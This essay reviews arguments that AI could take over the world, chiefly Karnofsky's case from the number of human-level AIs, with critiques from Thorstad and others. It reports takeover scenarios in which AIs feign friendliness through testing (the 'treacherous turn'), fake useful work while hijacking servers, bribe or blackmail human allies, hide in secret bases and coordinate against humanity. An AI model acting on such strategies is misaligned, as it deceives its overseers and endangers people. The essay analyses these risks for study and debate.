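# Arguing for AI takeover risk from deliberately weak capability assumptions

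## The usual argument for AI takeover and the version with weaker assumptions

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survived. In the standard argument for this risk, an AI far cleverer than any human wins because nobody can match its plans or weapons. The alternative argument is that a great many AIs, each about as able as a capable person, could win through their numbers and by working together.

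That alternative is a weak-assumption argument, a case that AI could take over even if it is less capable than the arguer may in fact expect. It assumes only human-level AIs, each able to do roughly what a capable person working remotely at a computer can do. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Part of its appeal is tactical, since it may reach the many people who stop listening when they hear of a godlike machine.

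### The standard argument

The fullest statement of the standard argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, highlights a comparison that Bostrom took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI: the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom expects such a gap because software has advantages over brains. Its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and faster processors.

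The researcher Katja Grace described the takeover in four stages in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. Once it does most of the improving, recursive self-improvement begins, in which each improved AI makes further improvements faster or better. Bostrom calls the outcome an intelligence explosion. The AI then prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

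The secrecy explains why nobody would step in. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a "treacherous turn". A weak AI that wants something its makers do not want has good reason to cooperate. It cooperates better as it gets smarter, so test results become more reassuring until the AI is strong enough to strike.

In Bostrom's account, the AI would win through six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research (which includes new weapons) and making money. An AI has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so being better than the best human hacker would not be enough. Bostrom also thinks an AI could use one skill to gain others. For example, an AI that excelled only at AI research could build itself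 the social skills it lacked.

An AI with enough of these powers would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. A single project would have to advance quickly to get that far ahead. Bostrom considers it highly likely that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years, which might leave rivals no time to catch up. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the importance of speed in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If a team with a budget of a billion dollars became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage,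 especially if it took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such change. The standard argument therefore depends on a discontinuity, a sudden large jump in ability between one AI system and those before it.

### What the weaker version leaves out

The weak-assumption argument drops superintelligence, nanotechnology and recursive self-improvement. Each has attracted its own doubters, for different reasons.

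Much of the doubt about superintelligence concerns how much power intelligence gives. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be to humans what humans are to mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes in the reading group, asked what follows if the relation is more like that of an elephant to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) develops the point with two imaginary people, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from knowledge and institutions that other people built up over generations, rather than from his own brain. Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people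 several years even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant scientist, worked on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might save a good deal of labour on one project without being more capable than a whole society.

There may also be less room above human ability than Bostrom supposes. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and weather is chaotic enough that a much better mind might forecast it only a little further ahead. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room in most areas that matter, though she calls the question open. Brundage reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested AI could hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Computers would then be about as smart as people but have quicker access to knowledge, which is close to what the weaker argument assumes.

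Nanotechnology enters the argument as a way to explain how a hidden AI without an army could overpower existing armies. Here the word means machines built atom by atom that could copy themselves and make other things, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes Drexler's mature version as programmable "nanofactories", desktop-sized or larger, that work from common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Drexler also argued that nanofactories could quickly make more nanofactories. Open Philanthropy reproduces a list of projected capabilities that includes production systems able to double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, one factory would become a billion in about three and a half days if there were enough materials.

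Nobody has built a nanofactory, and a reader who thinks the technology is impossible, or a century away, may think any takeover story that uses it is fiction. Living cells do contain machines that work with atomic precision, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins, but a ribosome is much more limited than a general-purpose factory. Drexler himself told GiveWell that the idea does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

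### Thorstad's case against self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement has drawn the most careful criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim about its growth after that.

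Bostrom's model of that growth is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose the AI does its own improving, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and becomes infinite at a finite date. In Bostrom's worked example, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. By comparison, exponential growth with a doubling every two years takes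 twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The opening one is about the burden of proof, since a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. The others concern what tends to slow growth down:

- Good ideas get harder to find, much as a pond gets harder to fish once the easy fish are gone. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it yielded less than one.
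- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves.
- Physical limits bite. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the hardware beneath it. The transistor count of leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

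Thorstad then examines the evidence for Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. Economists who measured the effort found that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that enormous increases in money and staff made up the difference. On those figures, recalcitrance was rising. The philosopher David Chalmers, who also defended the argument, had claimed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when the average person could not have. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.

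These arguments are strong against the confident version of the explosion, in which ability multiplies a thousandfold in months, but much weaker against modest gains. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. In the comments on Harris's plain-language summary of the paper, readers also objected that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he never meant diminishing returns to settle the matter alone, and that his subject was a technological singularity, which he distinguishes from an economic one. Another commenter pointed out that an economic boom would not by itself produce an AI smart enough to overpower everyone.

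In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) think neither side has made a fully convincing case. They also raise a conceptual problem with Chalmers's claim, which amounts to *C* = *a* × *I*, where *C* is the capacity to design intelligent systems, *I* is intelligence and *a* is a positive constant. The formula makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied. If minds can only be ranked, so that one can be smarter than another but never "10% smarter", design capacity can't be proportional to intelligence.

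The weaker argument does not depend on this dispute, because a reader can accept everything Thorstad says and still expect human-level AI. Thorstad commends attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity, though he thinks they require extra work. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rivals have time to compete for power and humanity has time to react. If the AIs have only mundane abilities such as hacking, making money and persuading people, someone has to show in detail how those abilities would lead to catastrophe, and Thorstad does not think anyone has yet. If the danger is further away, the case for acting today is weaker.

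### How academic writers separate the two arguments

Bales and colleagues separate two arguments. The Problem of Power-Seeking is that advanced AI systems may seek power, get it and use it disastrously. The Singularity Hypothesis is that human-level AI will set off rapid further progress. That progress could produce the very capable AI that then seeks power, or a power-seeking AI could start it in order to become stronger. But the power-seeking argument doesn't depend on the singularity, because Bales and colleagues give more than one reason why an AI that wanted power would get it. The one closest to Bostrom's is "supercapability". Another is "supernumerosity", for which they cite Karnofsky. Because software is easy to copy, capable AIs could become very numerous and, if they cooperated, take power through their numbers. People might also hand power over, for example if an army put AI in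 charge of its drones.

Grace's 2022 outline of the basic case has a similar structure. Its third step is that a set of badly motivated superhuman AIs could take control of the future, which Grace writes is true if "at least one of" several routes is open. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, through overwhelming skill at technology and strategy or through an intelligence explosion, or it might gradually gain money and influence until it was in charge. Even the quick route need not require intelligence far above ours, since minds only slightly more intelligent than ours may be able to think of some highly destructive ideas.

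Because the routes are alternatives, refuting one leaves the others standing. An "or" of this kind does not show that any of them works, however, and Grace, who lists many gaps in the outline, adds a question that applies to all of them: how much thinking would the AIs do in total, and how much of it would go towards their own ends? AIs that together slightly outdid von Neumann could probably not take over the world. AIs that together matched a million modern civilisations probably could. Human-level AI in large numbers falls somewhere between, and the outline does not say where. (Grace's AIs are also somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so even the gradual route starts from a stronger premise than Karnofsky's.)

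### Could win, would try

The argument so far concerns whether AI could win if it tried, and Karnofsky's post deliberately sets aside whether it would try. The usual reasons for thinking that it might try start with misalignment, which means that an AI's goals conflict with what its makers or users intended. Bostrom and others add two claims. The first is that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that some intermediate aims help with nearly any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Both claims have critics, and a reader may reject them and still accept that a large population of AIs would be formidable.

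The two questions are connected in one respect, because assuming that an AI is less capable also means assuming, to some degree, that it has less reason to attempt a takeover. Grace remarks that taking over the universe would help a little with most human goals, including her own search for romance, and that nobody attempts it because it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". Similarly, the harder takeover is for an AI, the fewer goals would make it worth attempting.

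### Lower bounds and mottes

People who argue from weak assumptions often want to show that the danger is at least a certain size. If an airline allows 23 kilograms of luggage and the books in a suitcase weigh 25, the suitcase is over the limit whatever the clothes weigh. Similarly, if AIs with merely human abilities could defeat humanity, then it seems that more capable ones could too, and nobody has to settle the dispute about superintelligence first. The suitcase reasoning works only if the weight of the books is right and nothing else in the suitcase can reduce the total. Whether the argument about AI meets both conditions has to be tested separately.

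A less friendly name for the same practice is motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to a bolder one once the challenge has passed. The name comes from Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, an attack on postmodernist philosophy. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by pleasant but lightly protected land, the bailey. Nobody wanted to live in the tower, which was dark and damp, but the owners could retreat there under heavy attack and reoccupy the land once the attackers gave up. Shackel thought the postmodernists he criticized held exciting doctrines they could not defend, and fell back on dull, defensible ones when challenged.

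In the argument about AI, the motte might be that a vast number of human-level AIs could overpower humanity if they tried, and the bailey that a superintelligence is coming and will almost certainly kill everyone. There is nothing wrong with believing both. In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel explained that a motte-and-bailey is strictly a body of claims, not a fallacy. The basic fallacy it makes possible is to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. Different people can play the two parts, with some believers advancing the bold doctrine while others protect it by defending the modest one.

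## Karnofsky's argument from the number of human-level AIs

Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* for people who find the idea of AI going to war with humanity comical. The post opened a Cold Takes series on misaligned AI. By "defeat" he means that AIs literally kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and to consider only what would happen next.

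Karnofsky shifts the burden of proof by setting aside whether AIs would want to attack humanity. Very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and if people are about to build one, he thinks they should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. He expects to talk past anyone who believes AI could never win a fight against humanity.

Karnofsky then recaps the standard argument in a few lines, including Bostrom's superpowers, and tells readers who already accept it that they "might skip down to the next major section". They would be skipping the argument from human-level AIs, so he wrote that argument for people whom Bostrom had not convinced. He does not withdraw the standard argument.

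### From one AI to several hundred million

The argument starts from a single human-level AI system, built around 2036. Karnofsky assumes that such a system costs far more to develop than to run, much as Windows cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs a customer to run. Whoever trained the AI would therefore have enough computing power to run a great many copies.

He took his numbers from the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computing needs of such an AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives the amount of AI work that the same computing could do:

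10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years, or several hundred million copies working for about a year each.

The answer is a total amount of work, which a developer could divide differently. The same amount of computing could run 3.8 billion copies for a month or 32 million for ten years. The number of copies that could run at once depends on the machines' speed, and so on how long the training took. If it took a year, the machines could run 317 million copies at once. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 review of such estimates, assumes a training run of 100 days, a common length for leading models. Machines that completed 10³⁰ operations in that time could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

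The running cost matters just as much, and here Karnofsky chose a low figure, about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Raising it tenfold cuts the population tenfold:

| | 10¹⁴ operations per second (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁵ operations per second (Cotra's central estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running for a year | 317 million | 32 million |
| Compared with the staff of Intel or Google | over 1,000 times as many | over 100 times as many |
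| Compared with the US armed forces, including reserves | over 100 times as many | over 10 times as many |
| Share of the world's working-age population | about 6% | about 0.6% |
| Growth needed to equal all 7.9 billion people | 25-fold | 250-fold |

Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would increase his total number of AIs. This is possible because those assumptions also allow for AI that arrives later and takes more computing to train. If each AI needs the higher amount of computing to run, training would have to use more than 10³¹ operations for the total to exceed 317 million.

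Even 32 million AIs would far outnumber any company or army, but the comparison with humanity is less secure. Karnofsky's conclusion concerns an AI population "in the same ballpark" as all humans or larger, while his opening figure, which he calls a starting point, is about 4% of the human population. Human-level AIs could earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on existing hardware. The conclusion depends on this growth, unless a smaller number of very productive AIs could match all of humanity. Karnofsky thinks they might, since each could have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and their "virtual economy" could end up at least as big as the human one.

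He also compares numbers of workers rather than hours worked, which understates how much work the AIs could do. An AI that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee. At that rate, 317 million AIs would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

### Whether anyone could afford it

In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³⁰ would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price of computing halved every two and a half to four years, the same run would cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Cotra assumed that maximum spending on one training run would rise to about $100 billion by 2040. Karnofsky acknowledges that 10³⁰ operations is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what will be available in 2036. He chose an early date because he finds it helpful to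 picture AI arriving relatively soon.

A later projection, in *Counting AGIs*, is more favorable to Karnofsky's assumption. It uses a model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to estimate the largest feasible training run for each year to 2040. The projected run for 2036 is 2.6 × 10³⁰ operations, limited by electricity, and the projection passes Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ in 2034. If each copy needs as much compute as he assumes, the 2036 run would correspond to about 820 million copies for a year. The uncertainty grows with each year of extrapolation, but 10³⁰ operations by 2036 no longer looks extravagant.

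A smaller gap in the reasoning is that the company may not own the computers it used for training. If it had spent all its money renting them, it couldn't afford to run copies. But it would probably not be short of money for long if the AI worked, and a company that owned its computers could run the copies on them.

### Estimates based on real models

Karnofsky had to guess how much computing power a human-level AI would need, because nobody had built one. Later estimates start from existing models and chips. *Counting AGIs* sets out a calculation by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for OpenAI's GPT-4. The model produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes roughly 10¹² operations, so the computers that trained GPT-4 could produce about 3 million tokens per second. Davidson treated 10 tokens per second as a human pace, which gives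 300,000 copies. Each copy would need 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure, though GPT-4 falls well short of his human-level AI. Davidson expected each new generation to multiply the number of copies by ten, reaching about 30 million for GPT-6.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The estimate starts from the output of OpenAI's models, about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so on a simple count OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same task. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the count to between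 2.4 million and 24 million. All such counts are rough, and when Epoch AI combined the two approaches, its 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI also tried dividing by the computing power of a brain, which is close to Karnofsky's method. OpenAI's hardware could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. If each brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ gives about 1.2 million AIs running round the clock, which would work as many hours as 3.5 million people working eight hours a day. The 3.5 million figure is half of Epoch AI's central estimate, so the two agree quite well given the width of the interval. His figure for the computing power each AI needs was not obviously too low, at least for the tasks that AI could do in 2025.

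A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, considered the whole supply of AI chips rather than one company. Chip production depends on a scarce kind of memory, so they projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips this would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of the group's research, gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models of 2026. Running nonstop, they would supply the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

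With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound.

So by the end of 2027 there could be enough hardware for between a tenth and a half of Karnofsky's opening population, nine years before the date he used. Two differences keep this from confirming his scenario. He imagined a single developer with all the copies, whereas many companies share the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of AI computing power in 2025. If they kept that share and spent all of it on running agents, they would have between about 7 million and 51 million among them. The other difference is in what each agent can do. Li and Bye count hours, and they point out that agents can work much faster than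 people but that the quality of the work varies. Karnofsky's AIs can do anything a remote worker can. (Li and Bye also warn that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware, and that demand may not keep up with it.)

The growth Karnofsky needed has been quick so far. Total computing capacity from AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a 25-fold increase takes a little under three years and a 250-fold increase a little under five. Capacity for running agents can grow faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that increase with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, as measured on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill.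 If running costs fell as fast, a tenfold mistake in Karnofsky's figure would delay his scenario by less than a year.

This growth is not guaranteed, and some events that might keep AI at a human level would also limit the number of AIs. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", in which progress stalls just as AI reaches roughly human ability. Governments might impose a pause, for example, or a war between China and Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, so that AIs could run only on existing hardware. How many human-level AIs there could be therefore depends partly on why AI stays at that level.

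### How the AIs would use their numbers

Large numbers would not be enough for AIs to defeat humans who could switch off their servers. Karnofsky accepts that this ability would make a takeover harder, and in an appendix to the Cold Takes post he sketches ways the AIs might get around it. He calls the sketch speculative and does not rely on any one of these ways for his argument.

In the main version, people create huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and put them to work in companies, vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, just as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. Scattered incidents occur, but not enough to make the world give up on AI.

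The AIs need somewhere to run servers and factories without interference, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit human allies by bribery, deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment after the takeover. The allies would rent the servers and own the property on paper, so the authorities might see nothing wrong. Alternatively, the AIs could exploit security holes in a company's systems and use its machines for their own purposes while faking signs of useful work. If they already operated enough military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

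The AIs could use a safe base to earn money, recruit more people, build weapons and break into computer systems elsewhere. Governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. When the AIs at the base were ready, AIs around the world would join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but might then struggle to use their own servers and robots.

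A government might even build the AIs a protected base without any plotting on their part. It would have good reason to take an interest in a training run that cost hundreds of billions of dollars and promised a military advantage. If it feared sabotage or theft by a rival, it might house the project at a fortified site with its own power supply.

Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs only a few human-level AIs. He describes it with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because most of the world's computing power would be free for other uses. One AI that broke into a few servers could copy itself, find some human allies and pay for more machines, perhaps while posing as a trading firm. This weakens the idea that limiting the number of AIs would be enough to prevent a takeover. But it also changes the argument, because the first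 AI would have to escape and stay hidden without the help of many copies.

Karnofsky briefly answers some common objections. One is that AIs lack bodies. He asks readers to imagine a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. Most people would find that alarming. Others hope for a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have their own AIs and none can dominate. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against people. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars have them too, and that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

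The reply about the balance of power follows from the starting assumption that the AIs coordinate, and gives no independent reason to expect that they would. The sketch of the war is open to challenge even if they do, and a critic argued the same year that AIs of merely human ability would lose.

### The interview with Wiblin

A year later, Karnofsky was more open about the persuasive purpose. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), Rob Wiblin suggested that a population explosion among AIs could lead to the same outcome as superintelligence by a different mechanism.

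Karnofsky agreed, and said that people who were sceptical about what "smart" means and what it can do should forget about the concept. He believed one could make the entire case for extreme concern "assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human", and he was generally happy to discuss the risks entirely on those terms. He thought worries about superintelligence might still be right, but were not always necessary and "can sideline people".

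Wiblin thought it was a shame that so few people had made the argument from numbers. Many had lost interest because they doubted superintelligence, and he partly blamed himself and others who had tried to raise the alarm. Both men were speaking as advocates, and Wiblin and Harris disclose that Open Philanthropy was the podcast's largest funder and that Karnofsky's wife was president of the AI company Anthropic. Still, the tactic as Karnofsky describes it is not deceptive. He says openly that he takes superintelligence seriously and leaves it out because the argument doesn't need it.

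In the 2022 post, Karnofsky assumed AIs with "similar capabilities to humans", but in the interview the AIs are as capable as the most capable humans. This difference matters for tasks like designing a weapon or breaking into a military network, where a hundred million of the world's best virologists and hackers would be much more dangerous than a hundred million ordinary office workers.

### What the argument still assumes

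The post already leaned towards the stronger description. Its AIs have skills like those of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, while a human expert usually has only one of those careers. If copies of a single model could do all three jobs, that model would be more capable than any individual person, even if it never outdid the best specialist in any field. "Human-level" therefore assumes considerable ability, and a reader who pictures an average employee is imagining weaker AIs than Karnofsky's premise describes.

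Karnofsky's largest assumption is that the AIs would coordinate. He makes it openly but says little about how coordination would work. A footnote to the Cold Takes post suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. They would also need compatible goals, some reason to trust each other and a way to stop any of them from warning people, all of which are harder to get than a means of communication. Coordination might be easier for copies of one model because they are so alike. His answer on the balance of power also requires AIs from rival companies and countries to join the same side.

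Karnofsky was less confident on this point in the interview. When he and Wiblin discussed why misaligned AI might not kill everyone, he said that near-human-level AIs might have their own goals but "might not be able to coordinate very well". He added that they might also be unable to overcome people reliably, and so end up cooperating with them. He was describing an early stage, before AIs became more powerful, but the numbers argument relies on AIs much like these.

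The argument also assumes that the AIs could turn research into weapons. Instead of nanotechnology, Karnofsky mentions biological weapons, robots that build military equipment, and hacking thorough enough to disable or control most other people's machines. These are much easier to believe in than nanofactories, because people already make weapons, robots and malicious software. But no human group has done this on the scale required, in secret or under attack. The AIs would need a vast research and manufacturing effort rather than a single brilliant idea, and that would take laboratories, materials and time. Hundreds of millions of researchers could shorten the thinking, but they could not speed up every experiment or factory by the same amount.

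### The efficiency loop

Thorstad's criticisms of recursive self-improvement apply to part of the later growth Karnofsky expects in the number of AIs, but not to his initial figure, which depends only on the computing power needed to train and run an AI. Karnofsky expects AIs to find ways of running more AIs on the same hardware, and the larger population to find further ways. This is a mild form of self-improvement, since it adds workers without necessarily making any of them smarter.

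In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described how AIs might repeatedly improve their own efficiency. He said human researchers had already cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of something like 15 to 18 over several years, perhaps a decade, mostly by sitting at computers and trying out ideas. AIs that could do the same job might make themselves twice as efficient, and the same chips could then run twice as many of them. If twice as many AIs could double efficiency again, he said, "there's really no telling where that ends".

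Where it ends depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

- If every doubling needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months because there are twice as many researchers, then three months, and so on. The growth would become infinite within two years if nothing else got in the way.
- If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, each takes a year and growth is steady.
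- If each needs four times as much, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, and the loop fades.

Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find is a reason to expect one of the slower cases. In a report that Epoch AI published in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may also be limited by how well they can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Twice as many researchers would then do less than twice as much useful research. Karnofsky himself expected bottlenecks wherever progress depends on building things or running experiments in the physical world.

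Karnofsky distinguishes his picture from the familiar idea of a simple program that rewrites its own source code. He thought Yudkowsky probably had something faster and more extreme in mind, whereas Karnofsky imagined months or years between near-human AI and very powerful systems. His loop also resembles an old pattern in economic history, in which more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources supported more people. The pattern broke down a couple of hundred years ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. It could start again with AIs, since anyone with more money can run more of them.

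However, nothing in the loop keeps the AIs at a human level. Karnofsky notes in the Cold Takes post that a developer could use its computing power to run fewer copies of a larger model instead of more copies of the same one. Developers would face this choice after every efficiency gain, and some would surely choose larger models if those were also smarter. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the loop could make AI "very capable very fast". Someone who accepts the loop to argue that there would be many AIs has therefore also accepted a good part of the case for superintelligence, unless something limits ability without also limiting efficiency.

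Karnofsky told Wiblin that explosively fast progress was a key premise, and that most of the rest of his argument didn't make much sense without it. If AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, another decade at about that level and a third decade slightly above it, he "wouldn't really be that worried", because people could adapt as they went. His case for concern depends on AI arriving and multiplying faster than institutions can respond, even if it is no smarter than a human.

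## The objection that human-level AIs would lose

An argument from weak capability assumptions puts a lower bound on the risk of takeover only if the weaker AIs would win. If hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would lose a war with humanity, anyone who still expects a takeover has to argue that AIs will become superintelligent.

In 2022 a critic examined three accounts of takeover, by Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky, each of which describes a different AI. Karnofsky assumed roughly human abilities. Cotra imagined a general-purpose AI scientist whose many copies would produce decades' worth of innovation in months. Yudkowsky described an AI much smarter than people that orders proteins over the internet and uses them to build nanomachines. The critic thought these differences did not affect the objections, but some of the replies work only for the smartest of the three AIs.

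### Research, weapons and followers

All three accounts rely on AIs to speed up science, but the critic doubted that more minds would do so. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years. Funding and the number of researchers have also grown, yet it is not clear that science or the economy advances much faster. Larger civilisations did not consistently make faster progress, and population changes do little to explain why the Islamic Golden Age ended or why the Scientific Revolution began in Europe. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that there are already enough researchers to find an idea once the groundwork is in place. If institutions, instruments and data limit the pace of research, a hundred million extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

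Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The critic answered that Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs through self-play. A scientist cannot learn how a virus behaves this way.

One commenter disagreed, accepting that science needs more than many clever people, but thought that intelligence and numbers were obviously major factors. The commenter said that costs in many industries fall predictably as investment accumulates, and cited AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what AI could do for research. The commenter also argued that if ideas have to build up gradually, a society of AIs that thinks and communicates faster than people would build them up faster. Other readers added that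 AIs would help to gather evidence and make instruments, and that better simulations could replace some experiments. One of them argued that academics and companies have little reason to build general simulation tools because they get credit or profit only for results in their own narrow fields.

The growth in papers supports the critic less than it seems to. If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, progress could have stayed level even though the extra researchers were helping a great deal. The number of papers also grew gradually, with a hundredfold increase over seventy years, or a doubling about every ten and a half years. Hundreds of millions of new researchers arriving within a year would be a much more sudden change. But AlphaFold is mixed evidence against the critic, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AIs would probably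 speed up research, but they would help least in fields where every result requires a slow experiment.

Another writer who worked through Karnofsky's post in 2022 came to a similar view. Inventions have to go through prototypes, trials and regulatory approval, and it is not obvious that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers productively within about a year. The writer still found a takeover plausible and did not think it depended on such large numbers.

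Weapons take time to build even when the science is known. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic expected any new weapon that could defeat humanity to need years, along with precision factories, particular raw materials and skills that people learn only on the job. An AI would have to test a biological weapon extensively to be sure that it worked the first time, and keeping the work secret would make all of this harder.

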